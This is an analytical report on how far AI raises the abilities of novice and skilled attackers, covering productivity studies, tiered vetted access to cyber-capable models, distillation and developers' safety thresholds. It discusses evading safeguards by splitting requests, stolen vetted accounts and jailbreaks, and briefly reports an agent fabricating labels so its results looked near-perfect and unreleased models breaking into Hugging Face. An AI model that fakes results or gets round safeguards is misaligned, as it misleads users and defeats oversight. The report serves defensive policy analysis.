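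Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread). AI raised scores by 1.242 standard deviations in the less educated group and 0.834 in the more educated group, which cut the latter's lead to 0.139. Less educated people with AI did much better than more educated people without it.

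Cruces and colleagues then took the assistant away and asked everyone further questions about the same problem. Less educated people who had used AI did only 0.171 standard deviations better than those who had not. If attackers are similar, a developer can take away most of what they gained from AI by banning their accounts.

The largest recent study, *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also found that the best workers did worse with AI. It analysed an experiment that Alibaba ran in early 2024 with 5,940 new customer-service agents. Access to an AI assistant raised customers' ratings of the weakest fifth of agents by 0.81 points on a five-point scale and lowered those of the best fifth by 0.28. The best agents used the assistant in only about 18% of their chats. When they did, they seem to have spent more time in other customers' chats and answered more slowly.

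The gain for the weakest agents is less impressive than it looks. Their customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days, so the agents had become quicker and better liked without solving more problems. The estimated gain of 0.81 is also almost the same as the rise in these agents' ratings, from 2.18 to 2.98. That would mean similar agents without the assistant did not improve at all, which is surprising, because people chosen for a bad month usually do better in the next one. Some of the weakest agents' gain, and some of the strongest agents' loss, may be due to this tendency to return towards the average.

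### Where AI widened the gap or did harm

In Kenya, researchers gave small-business owners an AI mentor and found no significant average effect on revenue or profit. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, explain that owners who had been doing well did better while those who had been doing badly did worse, a difference the average hid. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which advice they chose to follow.

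*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* shows how much the benefit of GPT-4 depends on the task. The study tested 758 Boston Consulting Group staff, about half of them on 18 product-development tasks that the researchers had already checked GPT-4 could do well. Consultants with the model completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it. According to a review by Cruces and colleagues, the quality of their work rose by about 43% for the weaker half and 17% for the stronger half.

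The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but the right answer also depended on details in interview notes. The researchers had designed the task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without guidance.

| Group | Correct answers | Rating for coherence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 5.86 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 6.90 |
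| GPT-4 and training in how to use it | 60% | 7.33 |

Consultants with AI were wrong more often, but graders found their answers more coherent. The trained group did worst, though its difference from the untrained group could be due to chance. These averages show that AI made consultants less accurate, but not whether it hurt the weaker consultants more.

The most quoted evidence that AI slows experts down comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a trial by METR. Sixteen programmers did 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them 20% faster. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalysed the data with a method suited to small samples and got a range from 0.2% faster to 41.6% slower, so the trial narrowly fails to rule out the possibility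 that AI had no effect.

In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) instead estimated that AI cut the time programmers took by 18% for ten of the original participants and by 4% for 47 new ones. Both estimates are consistent with no effect, but METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, since between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The earlier slowdown therefore probably applies to the tools of early 2025, not to today's.

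Everyone in the first trial was experienced, so it could not show whether beginners gain more. Other studies of programmers have found conflicting results. Cruces and colleagues cite three field experiments with 4,867 programmers, in which AI raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with larger gains among less experienced programmers. They also cite a study of more than 160,000 programmers that found gains mainly among the experienced. That study did not randomly assign the tools, so its result may partly reflect who chose to use them and for what.

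### When someone has to judge the answer

*AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (An, 2025) suggests an explanation for these mixed results. On routine, well-defined tasks, AI raises less skilled people to a competent standard that more skilled people already meet. On complex tasks, the user has to define the problem, judge the answers and steer the model towards better ones, so AI amplifies the expertise people already have.

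Dang and Nguyen use "judgement burden" for the expertise someone needs to tell good output from bad. The Kenyan owners had to judge the answers themselves, but the assistant in the American support study had learned from conversations handled by successful agents, so its suggestions were usually worth following. OECD's *Unlocking productivity with generative AI* (2025) also concludes that gains depend partly on users' expertise and their ability to evaluate the model's output.

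A simple model shows why reliability matters so much. Suppose the AI is right with probability *q*, and the user notices and corrects a wrong answer with probability *c*. The user then ends up with a right answer with probability *q* + (1 − *q*)*c*. The gap between an expert and a novice who both have AI is:

*gap = (1 − q) × (c of expert − c of novice)*

Suppose a novice corrects 10% of an AI's errors and an expert corrects 70%. If the AI is right half the time, the novice succeeds 55% of the time and the expert 85%. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the novice succeeds 95.5% of the time and the expert 98.5%, so the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to three.

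Experts keep more of their lead on long tasks. If a job has ten such steps and every one has to be right, an AI that is 95% reliable on each step gives the novice a 63% chance of finishing and the expert an 86% chance. With an AI that is 50% reliable, the chances are 0.3% and 20%. Better AI therefore greatly improves the novice's chances on long jobs, but it has to be very reliable before expertise stops mattering.

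The evidence for this explanation is still limited. An relies partly on informal observations of 10 to 20 colleagues at one software company, and acknowledges that these can only suggest hypotheses. The paper also says consultants benefited roughly equally on the tasks GPT-4 could do, although the original study found that the weaker half gained most. More fundamentally, "complex" is so vague that it could be used to explain any result after the fact.

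A fair test would first sort tasks by how hard their answers are to judge, then give both easy-to-judge and hard-to-judge tasks to novices and experts using the same model. The explanation would be wrong if novices gained as much as experts on tasks where they could not recognise a bad answer. It would also be less plausible if the weakest users did no better when an expert checked the output first.

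Dang and Nguyen ran a partial version of the second test with 170 economics students at a British university. For half of the course, one year's students received AI-generated study materials that a tutor had checked. The share of marks below an important grade boundary was 24.7 percentage points lower than the researchers would have expected, and the gains were concentrated among the weakest students. But nobody received unchecked materials, so the students may have benefited simply from having more to study.

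The Alibaba results are harder to explain this way. If AI narrows the gap between people on routine work, the best agents should gain little, but there is no obvious reason for them to get worse. Ni and colleagues' evidence suggests that the assistant disrupted a way of working that already suited them. That effect is separate from how well they judge the assistant's answers.

Users' judgment matters more with agents because agents give them more finished work to judge. In Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, 20 professionals had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. All of them used an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The data did not record who had actually left. When the researchers simply handed the agent the task, it made up that information from the same data it then used for its predictions,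 so its results looked almost perfect but meant nothing.

Fifteen people managed to train a model, and 11 of those models contained this error. People who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to hand in invalid work. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and checked the agent's work, and they tended to finish less. Counting only completed work would have made expertise look like a disadvantage. The sample is too small to settle much, but it shows that the problem persisted with a 2026 model.

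An expects experts to stay valuable as models improve, because the hardest and most valuable work will always be just beyond what AI can do reliably. That may be true for businesses, which have to outdo competitors using the same models. It is less convincing for attackers, who often don't need to do the hardest work. A company that never fixes an old flaw does not become harder to break into when models improve. Once AI can reliably exploit that flaw, an expert has little advantage over a novice against that company, even if experts remain far ahead against well-defended targets.

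If the explanation is right, AI should also narrow the gap between weaker and stronger attackers sooner in computer crime than in biology, where it takes much longer to find out that a model's advice was wrong.

### Small companies

For a company, the hard part may be finding out where AI is useful. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports an experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups. All of them received access to frontier models, credits to use them and technical training (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*). A randomly chosen group also studied how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business practices.

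The start-ups that saw these examples found 44% more uses for AI and completed 12% more tasks. They were 18% more likely to gain paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high. They also wanted 39.5% less outside investment, while their demand for staff did not change. Both groups had the same models, so the experiment measures the value of knowing how to organise around AI rather than the value of AI itself.

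The revenue figure is less certain than it looks. *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), the experiment's registered plan, lists the number of AI uses, an index of progress and company survival as main outcomes, and revenue as a secondary one. The revenue gains were also largest at the 90th percentile and above. With about 257 companies in each group, the top tenth is about 26 companies, so a few big successes could account for much of the difference. The companies reported their own AI uses, and those taught to look for them may also have been more willing to count them.

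If criminal gangs resemble these start-ups, a typical gang might gain modestly, while a few might gain a great deal and do most of the damage.

Start-ups built around AI also tend to have small, skilled teams. *AI-Native Firms* compares them with other start-ups of the same age in the same industry and finds that they were 25% smaller but had similar valuations. Their share of engineers was 13% higher, and their shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15% lower. The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds* adds that they favour senior people from elite universities. This pattern supports the view that small applied teams gain more from AI than novices do, but it does not prove that AI made the small teams more productive. The valuations may be similar because investors pay more for companies with impressive founders and AI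 products.

### Large firms

More than half of companies have invested in AI, although many smaller ones started only in 2026. Among those that invest, small companies spend somewhat more per employee, mostly on subscriptions and other running costs. Large companies also buy hardware and adapt AI tools to their own needs. Higher spending does not reliably mean better results. Forlini (2026), in *Buried in OpenAI's latest research*, reports that OpenAI found no correlation between AI use and revenue per employee.

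A large firm's most distinctive advantage may be its records. Alibaba trained its assistant on its own customer-service chats and order details. A firm with thousands of employees can use records of its best employees' work to help its newest ones, which a start-up with six staff cannot do. A large firm can also afford specialists to check a model's work, and some large firms get early access to restricted models.

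Size and age can also delay a company's gains from AI. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used US Census Bureau data on manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Companies that adopted industrial AI became less productive and profitable at first, before longer-term gains, and older companies had the worst losses. MIT Sloan attributes the older companies' difficulties to long-standing routines, layers of management and old computer systems. The data predate ChatGPT, so they are better evidence of how established organisations struggle to change than of what today's models are worth.

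Nobody seems to have repeated the start-up experiment with large firms, and without a common measure the evidence cannot show which size of company gains most. The experiment suggests that buying access to AI is not enough to benefit from it, even for a firm with a large budget.

### From businesses to attackers

A criminal gang has some of a start-up's advantages. It doesn't need approval from a legal department, has few old systems to protect and can ignore privacy rules. An intelligence service is more like a large firm, and its approvals and procedures may slow it down. But it also has experienced staff, and it could use records of past operations to train or guide a model, as Alibaba did with its customer chats.

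Attackers lack much of the help that start-ups received in Kim and colleagues' programme, which included mentors, classes and workshops with leading entrepreneurs. A gang can't openly recruit engineers or ask an AI company for technical support, and it can lose access to the models without warning. It can buy stolen accounts or ready-made criminal tools, but it has to trust the people who sell them. The gains of well-supported start-ups may therefore overstate what a typical gang would get from the same models.

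A larger number of skilled attackers could also change the value of their skills. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) found that exposure to AI raised the wages of less educated workers and lowered those of the most educated. It attributes this to AI making once-scarce skills common. Stolen data might similarly sell for less if many more people could steal it, which would reduce an attacker's profit but not the harm to victims.

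The results for weak workers carry over least well to novices working alone. Even the weakest support agent had been hired for the job, and the consultants were an elite group. Their employers also chose the tasks, supplied the tools and decided what counted as good work. A novice attacker has to do all of this alone, so is more like a struggling Kenyan shopkeeper than a new employee at Alibaba. Criminals who sell AI tools could change that by testing them before sale, much as the tutor checked the students' materials. The buyer would then need far less judgement and could gain as much as the weakest workers do in a well-run company.

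## Who can use the strongest models

Even a well-tested criminal tool is limited by the model it runs on, and most people cannot get the strongest models. At the end of 2026, AI developers' own staff had the best models, and organisations vetted by the developers had the next best. Everyone else could choose between commercial models that blocked most hacking work and open-weight models that were some months behind.

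### Inside the developers

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the two companies' internal debates. These sources said both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The replies Mills quotes are about safety, and neither company denies the gap.

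Accounts from anonymous insiders are good evidence that a gap exists but poor evidence of its size. Mills gives no test scores, and the best public demonstrations are in mathematics. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This is strong evidence of the model's reasoning ability, but it is little help in judging what the model could do to a defended network.

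Unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for testing, and that the company believes they would have prevented the incident. Developers' staff can therefore work with models that are both stronger and less restricted than those released to the public.

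A few months earlier, the gap had looked smaller. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that its staff were heavily using an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, agent work and generating data. The company saw a "noticeable improvement" on many tasks, though smaller than the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos. The lead may have grown quickly by November, or employees' accounts of the same lead may differ from those in official risk reports.

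Few people in these companies are likely to want to attack anyone, so the larger worry is theft. A thief who copied a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would get all of the model's abilities and could remove its safeguards. Theft would most benefit a group that could afford to run the model.

### Large firms and vetted defenders

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 through a programme described in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. In June, Anthropic announced about 150 more organisations in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

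Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million in credits. After that, the model would cost $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens. A small company could afford some use at that price, so the need for approval was what kept most people out. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. AI companies had begun to decide which security firms could use the best tools, which gave them some influence over which firms would do well.

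In June Anthropic also released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for the general public. If someone asked it about certain high-risk subjects in cyber security or biology, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Vetted organisations got Mythos 5, which did not have that restriction.

In October, Anthropic replaced these arrangements with three tiers of vetted access, described in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The table combines the rules with a test from Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. In the test, a model attempted attacks with many stages under each set of restrictions.

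| Access | Who can get it | Main uses | Attempts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Any customer | Ordinary work; most cyber work blocked | All, at the first prompt |
| Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Responding to attacks, studying malware | 46 of 50 |
| Red Team | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on a client's systems | None of 50 |
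| Specialized | A small group that Anthropic vets with the US government | Testing power grids, flight systems and bank transfers | Not stated |

With Red Team access, the model completed 34 of the 50 attempts, the same success rate as with no safeguards. With general access it completed none, and with Defense access it could have completed at most four. The difference between 0% and 68% depends entirely on which account the user holds, and it is far larger than the differences between novices and technical people in RAND's trial.

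The blocks may work less well against someone who disguises a request or splits it into harmless-looking parts. Attackers also have a reason to steal vetted accounts. The hacktivist in Anthropic's September report ran a whole campaign on stolen model access, and a Red Team login would be much more useful than an ordinary one. Anthropic requires enrolled organisations to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse, though it plans to offer an option without retention.

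Vetting probably keeps out novices better than it keeps out states. A novice has no company and no record of reporting flaws. An intelligence service could set up a plausible security firm, much as Russian operators set up a think tank in Latin America, and wait for approval. None of the public misuse cases described earlier involved such a firm.

OpenAI has a similar system. By June it had given vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions. Its Daybreak programme gained a second, higher tier in August (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*). In September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cyber security, and that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced cyber features. It acknowledged that the limits would also stop some legitimate defensive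 work.

In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a specialised model that security teams apply for through Daybreak. The company has also tried to reach defenders who have less money. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for those who protect essential services.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Developers justify early access by arguing that it lets defenders find and repair flaws before attackers have a comparable model. Mozilla's work on its Firefox browser is the best example. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla owns the code and employs people who can repair it, so it could fix each flaw quickly.

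Other partners also found many flaws. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters story, gives a total of at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, based on a survey of some of the partners. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. But fewer than half of those surveyed said how many flaws they had patched, so the survey doesn't show how much safer their software became.

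Outsiders can check only the flaws that Anthropic itself finds in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, and these are its figures for 2 November 2026, with one addition from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
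| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched, by Anthropic's count | 629 |
| Marked fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, by VulnCheck's count | 217 |

VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, calls the results a "staggering failure". *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports the company's breakdown of the ledger, in which 217 flaws were marked as fixed and another 4,866 had reached maintainers but were not. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them.

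The true share is probably higher. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two sets of figures and found that Anthropic's 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to the report. That brings the share to about 12%. Dividing the fixes by all 37,966 findings, as some of the criticism does, is also unfair because nobody has yet checked most of those findings.

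Well over half of the reports were also new to the ledger, which grew from 2,736 entries on 8 September to 7,349 on 2 November. That doesn't explain why so few of the older reports were fixed. About 2,300 entries were still open in September, and VulnCheck counted only 15 more fixes over the next eight weeks, which is very slow even if the ledger misses many fixes.

Much of the delay comes from checking whether a report is right. Anthropic says human review limits its speed, and it has sent thousands of unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 analysed so far, 19 were not security flaws and six were low severity. Cornelißen, who runs a much smaller scanning service that checks each finding before reporting it, says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. The comparison fits the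 view that careful checking matters more than finding more flaws, though he is describing his own service and only 15 projects.

VulnCheck also points out that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. This is weak evidence that the flaws were harmless. Anthropic withholds the details of a flaw to give the software's maintainers time to fix it, so attackers may not have known about many of them. Attackers also have plenty of older flaws to use instead.

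Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Early access seems to have helped organisations with the staff to make repairs much more than those that depend on volunteers. Restricting the sharing of findings can widen this gap. Quartz (2026) reports that in May Anthropic loosened its rules on sharing them, after lawmakers and others argued that secrecy could disadvantage smaller organisations.

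### States and the copying of models

Allied governments have used the restricted models and helped decide who else can. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* says NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month in its work with the company, though this doesn't show how much NATO's security improved. The US government helps vet Anthropic's top tier. Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time in 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company restored it for a set of US organisations after the government approved. Anthropic called this the lifting of export controls.

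Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that investors and executives wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, warned that developers might try to game rules based on benchmarks.

A state that cannot get approval could have its laboratories train a comparable model, its spies steal one, or its companies copy one by distillation. Distillation means training a new model on an existing model's answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this, as has the US government in an advisory.

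That is an accusation against commercial laboratories, which have their own reasons to copy a competitor. Proof that a company had done it would not show that the Chinese state had asked it to. Evidence of state direction might be an official order, public money for the copying, or an intelligence operation that used the copied model. The Chinese military researcher in Anthropic's September report used a privately hosted model alongside Claude. This shows that somebody in the military uses such models, but it doesn't show where that model came from.

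A government can benefit from a model without having ordered anyone to build it. If it can call on a company for help, it may be able to use whatever the company has built. If the company publishes the weights, neither a government nor a criminal gang needs its permission to use them.

Distillation usually transfers only part of a model's ability, while someone who steals the weights gets the whole model. A distilled model learns from the answers its makers collected from the original, so it tends to be weaker on subjects they asked little about. It may also copy the style of a good solution without learning how to solve new problems.

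Restricted release should make the copy even weaker in the most dangerous subjects, because a company collecting answers from Fable 5 would have received the older Opus 4.8's answers to high-risk cyber and biology questions. However, Anthropic says Mythos Preview's hacking ability comes from its general skill at coding and reasoning. If so, a company that copied only harmless programming work might still gain much of the ability the restrictions were meant to withhold.

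Moonshot, a Chinese company outside the vetted group, built an open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, that matched Mythos 5 on some of AISI's practice networks, though Anthropic had released stronger models by then. The result doesn't show how Moonshot achieved it, so it can't be used to judge how much distillation contributes.

Computing power is a separate constraint. Copied answers can save a laboratory some research, but training a model on them still takes large numbers of chips. Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, so they did not have to import them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major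 releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

The rule is too new to have had a measurable effect. If it works, it will slow commercial laboratories first. A government with its own supply of chips could still reserve them for military or intelligence work, so a delay to the next Kimi model would not necessarily delay the Chinese state as much.

### The delay for everyone else

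Such a delay would also affect people with no connection to China, because many small actors rely on open-weight models for work that commercial models refuse. Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro followed about five months later, in November. The lag was the same between Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which AISI compared for cost.

Two comparisons are weak evidence, and the lag may be longer on tasks that the open-weight models still fail. Both were about hacking, so they may not apply to biology. The lag behind the developers' internal models must be longer, because Anthropic's staff had Mythos 5 before its customers did.

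The lag also grows between releases. Suppose an open-weight model is five months behind when it comes out and its maker releases a new one every six months. The lag will reach 11 months just before the next release and average eight. With yearly releases, it would reach 17 months and average 11. Doubling the time between Moonshot's releases would therefore add about three months to the average lag, if each new model were still five months behind at release. The real effect could be smaller because other companies also release open-weight models.

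An open-weight model has advantages for an attacker beyond its abilities, because nobody checks who downloads it and no company can ban the user. In June, Anthropic's public customers could buy a model as capable as Mythos 5 for most purposes, but not for attacking a network. By November, anyone who could rent enough computing power could use Kimi K3.1 Pro to attack one. By then, vetted defenders had had access to Mythos 5 for about five months, or seven months if we count from the start of Project Glasswing, when they had the slightly older Mythos Preview.

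How much those months help defenders depends on how fast they fix flaws. If they fix a fraction *f* of the remaining flaws each month, the share left after *n* months is (1 − *f*)^*n*. At 10% a month, 59% of the flaws remain after five months. At 30% a month, 17% remain. Doubling the head start to ten months at the slower rate would still leave 35%. Fixing flaws faster can therefore help more than holding back a model for longer.

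The calculation assumes that a released fix protects everyone. Anthropic warns that a patch may not be widely installed, and many small companies install updates late or not at all. They may still be exposed long after the maker of their software has used its early access to release a fix.

The delay from restricted access also matters less to attackers who have other options. Some buy or steal access to commercial models, and many don't need a new flaw or the strongest model. Restricted access protects well-maintained systems most, because an attacker would need to find a new flaw in them. Attackers could already use weaker, publicly available models to exploit a five-year-old flaw in a small firm's software.

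## How findings on uplift set safety thresholds and priorities

AI developers decide how tightly to restrict a model partly by comparing it with capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add safeguards. Many thresholds name the person or group the model would help, so they reflect a view about whose gains are dangerous. These views also matter outside the companies, because developers' frameworks have served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

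### Who the thresholds name

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised in July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for both biology and cyber security. OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026, but announced in August that it would revise it (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). The other companies' thresholds in the table come from a comparison by the Frontier Model Forum.

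| Developer and threshold | Who the model would help | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People "with basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | Make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Develop and use a new weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist |
| OpenAI, biology, High | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | Create known threats |
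| OpenAI, biology, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model does all the work | Create a highly dangerous new threat; a model working alone also counts if it makes a regulated one |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Not named | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Not named | Attack many well-defended systems in new ways without human guidance |
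| Google DeepMind, cyber | Not named | Cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Amazon, cyber | Someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of hacking | Find valuable new flaws and automate attacks that use them |
| Microsoft, cyber, Critical | A low-skilled attacker, or a well-resourced expert | Exploit major flaws, or attack well-defended targets in new ways |

In biology, Anthropic and OpenAI each have a lower threshold for models that help people with some training make known weapons, and a higher one for models that help more capable people make new weapons. Neither company has a threshold for models that give experts a great deal of help with known weapons. A model that helps experts will often help novices too, and would then reach the lower threshold. But OpenAI's 2024 test gave a hint that experts might gain more than novices, and a model that helped only experts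 could make it much more likely that someone builds a known weapon without reaching either threshold.

OpenAI's definition of "novice" also excludes complete beginners. Hong's laboratory volunteers, half of whom came from biological fields, fit it fairly well. Most of the ten people who answered Zhang's written questions had studied subjects such as English and film, so they fall outside it. Their large gains are therefore only indirect evidence about the people OpenAI's threshold describes.

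Anthropic takes a well-resourced team to mean something like a programme with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from top universities. Without a model's help, such a team would need specialists, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred worldwide. An earlier threshold, which Anthropic added in March 2025, covered help to "moderately resourced state programs". The current wording could cover such a programme, but also a rich terrorist group.

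Anthropic measures a model's help against a 2023 baseline, and OpenAI's lower biological threshold uses the tools available in 2021. A fixed date keeps the standard from slipping as AI tools spread. If each model were compared only with the one before, small increases in help could add up to a large one without any single increase looking serious.

Cyber thresholds are less specific about who benefits. Anthropic's current policy has none, although the Frontier Model Forum lists one for the company. OpenAI's thresholds are based on how much of an attack a model can automate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, objects that AI might "massively boost humans" before it automates anything. Under OpenAI's thresholds, a model that made an experienced gang ten times as productive could stay below the High level as long as people still ran the attacks.

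Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to the formula for expected harm. It could cover both a small gain for thousands of people and a large gain for one group. However, applying it requires estimates of attackers and damage that model tests cannot provide.

### Threshold decisions in 2026

Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached its lower biological threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Anthropic therefore guards against its models significantly helping a science graduate make a known weapon, but does not think they can replace a world-leading specialist.

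The decision on Opus 5.5 is precautionary. No published trial has shown science graduates completing the whole process with any model, and Hong's trial of models from 2025 found no significant gain on the core tasks. The decision on Mythos 5.2 depends on small tests with experts. Mowshowitz agreed with that decision but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump.

His doubt is especially serious for the higher threshold because of how Anthropic defines it. A team with money, a laboratory and good young scientists may lack only a specialist. Its chance of success could stay close to zero while models improved at everything else, then rise sharply once a model could do the specialist's job.

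OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra shows that a judgement about a model's risk can change within weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that after a few days of tests, the company could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it had. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and worked out how to exploit them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release on 3 September.

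Under the framework, OpenAI should halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company stopped only part of the work. It paused activities that did not yet meet stricter security rules and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, while smaller runs continued. The partial pause may have been consistent with the framework, since OpenAI was writing the missing safeguards at the time, but the company decided for itself when they were good enough.

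### Large numbers of untrained users

If novices gain most, developers need to watch their ordinary customers, nearly all of whom are harmless. Anthropic reasoned this way in May 2025, when it decided that its security standard for the lower weapons threshold need not stop sophisticated insiders. It expected the danger to come from large numbers of people using a model without effective safeguards. It thought they were more likely to get such a model through a universal jailbreak (a single method that defeats safeguards on many kinds of request) than through theft.

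Refusals are the most direct defence against such users, but they work better with account monitoring. When OpenAI tested attempts to get past its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting at least one. If OpenAI closed the account after three refusals, that chance would fall to about 23%.

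Real attempts are not independent, a successful attack takes far more than one answer, and a banned user may open another account. But a novice usually needs many answers and does not know how to make a request look professional, so refusals and bans should hinder novices most.

In biology, DNA-synthesis screening adds a defence outside the model. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. The check happens when someone orders DNA, so it also applies to someone using an open-weight model that no developer can monitor. It would do less against a state laboratory that can make its own DNA.

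For computer security, the equivalent is fixing known flaws promptly, since inexperienced attackers have little reason to look for new ones. Irregular expects a larger volume of attacks would first overwhelm the staff who investigate alerts. It recommends designing systems so that one break-in does not give access to everything else, which helps even when a company installs a patch late.

The clearest warning sign would be novices completing an entire realistic task in a controlled trial. Higher scores on written questions would be weaker evidence, since scores rose in 2025 without a matching gain in laboratory performance. Investigators could also check crime data for a growing number of first-time offenders and for expert-looking attacks on small firms that skilled attackers used to ignore.

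### Skilled teams with agents

A skilled team may never send a request that looks dangerous by itself. Activity across a whole account gives better signs, such as agents working for hours with little human input, or one customer's agents contacting dozens of unrelated organisations. OpenAI says it refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk, and looks at more context when monitoring them.

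Vetted access lets real security companies do work that would look suspicious from a stranger. Because access can be stolen, developers need to check customers when they sign up and also check whether each account is doing the work its owner applied to do. According to Anthropic, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole access to AI models from some of their victims and used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Those requests seemed to the AI provider to come from a legitimate business.

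For biological work, an AI developer might want to know which laboratory a team belongs to and who supervises it. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes a programme that helps trusted developers build defences against pandemics. A team attempting a weapon would also have to hire people and buy equipment, so suppliers and universities may notice something that an AI company cannot.

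If small teams gain most, a controlled trial with beginners would give little warning. The relevant tests would give teams of experienced people a budget, several weeks and permission to build their own tools. Anthropic's expert trials are a start, but at about 16 hours they leave little time for a team to reorganise its work around a model.

### Stolen models and state programmes

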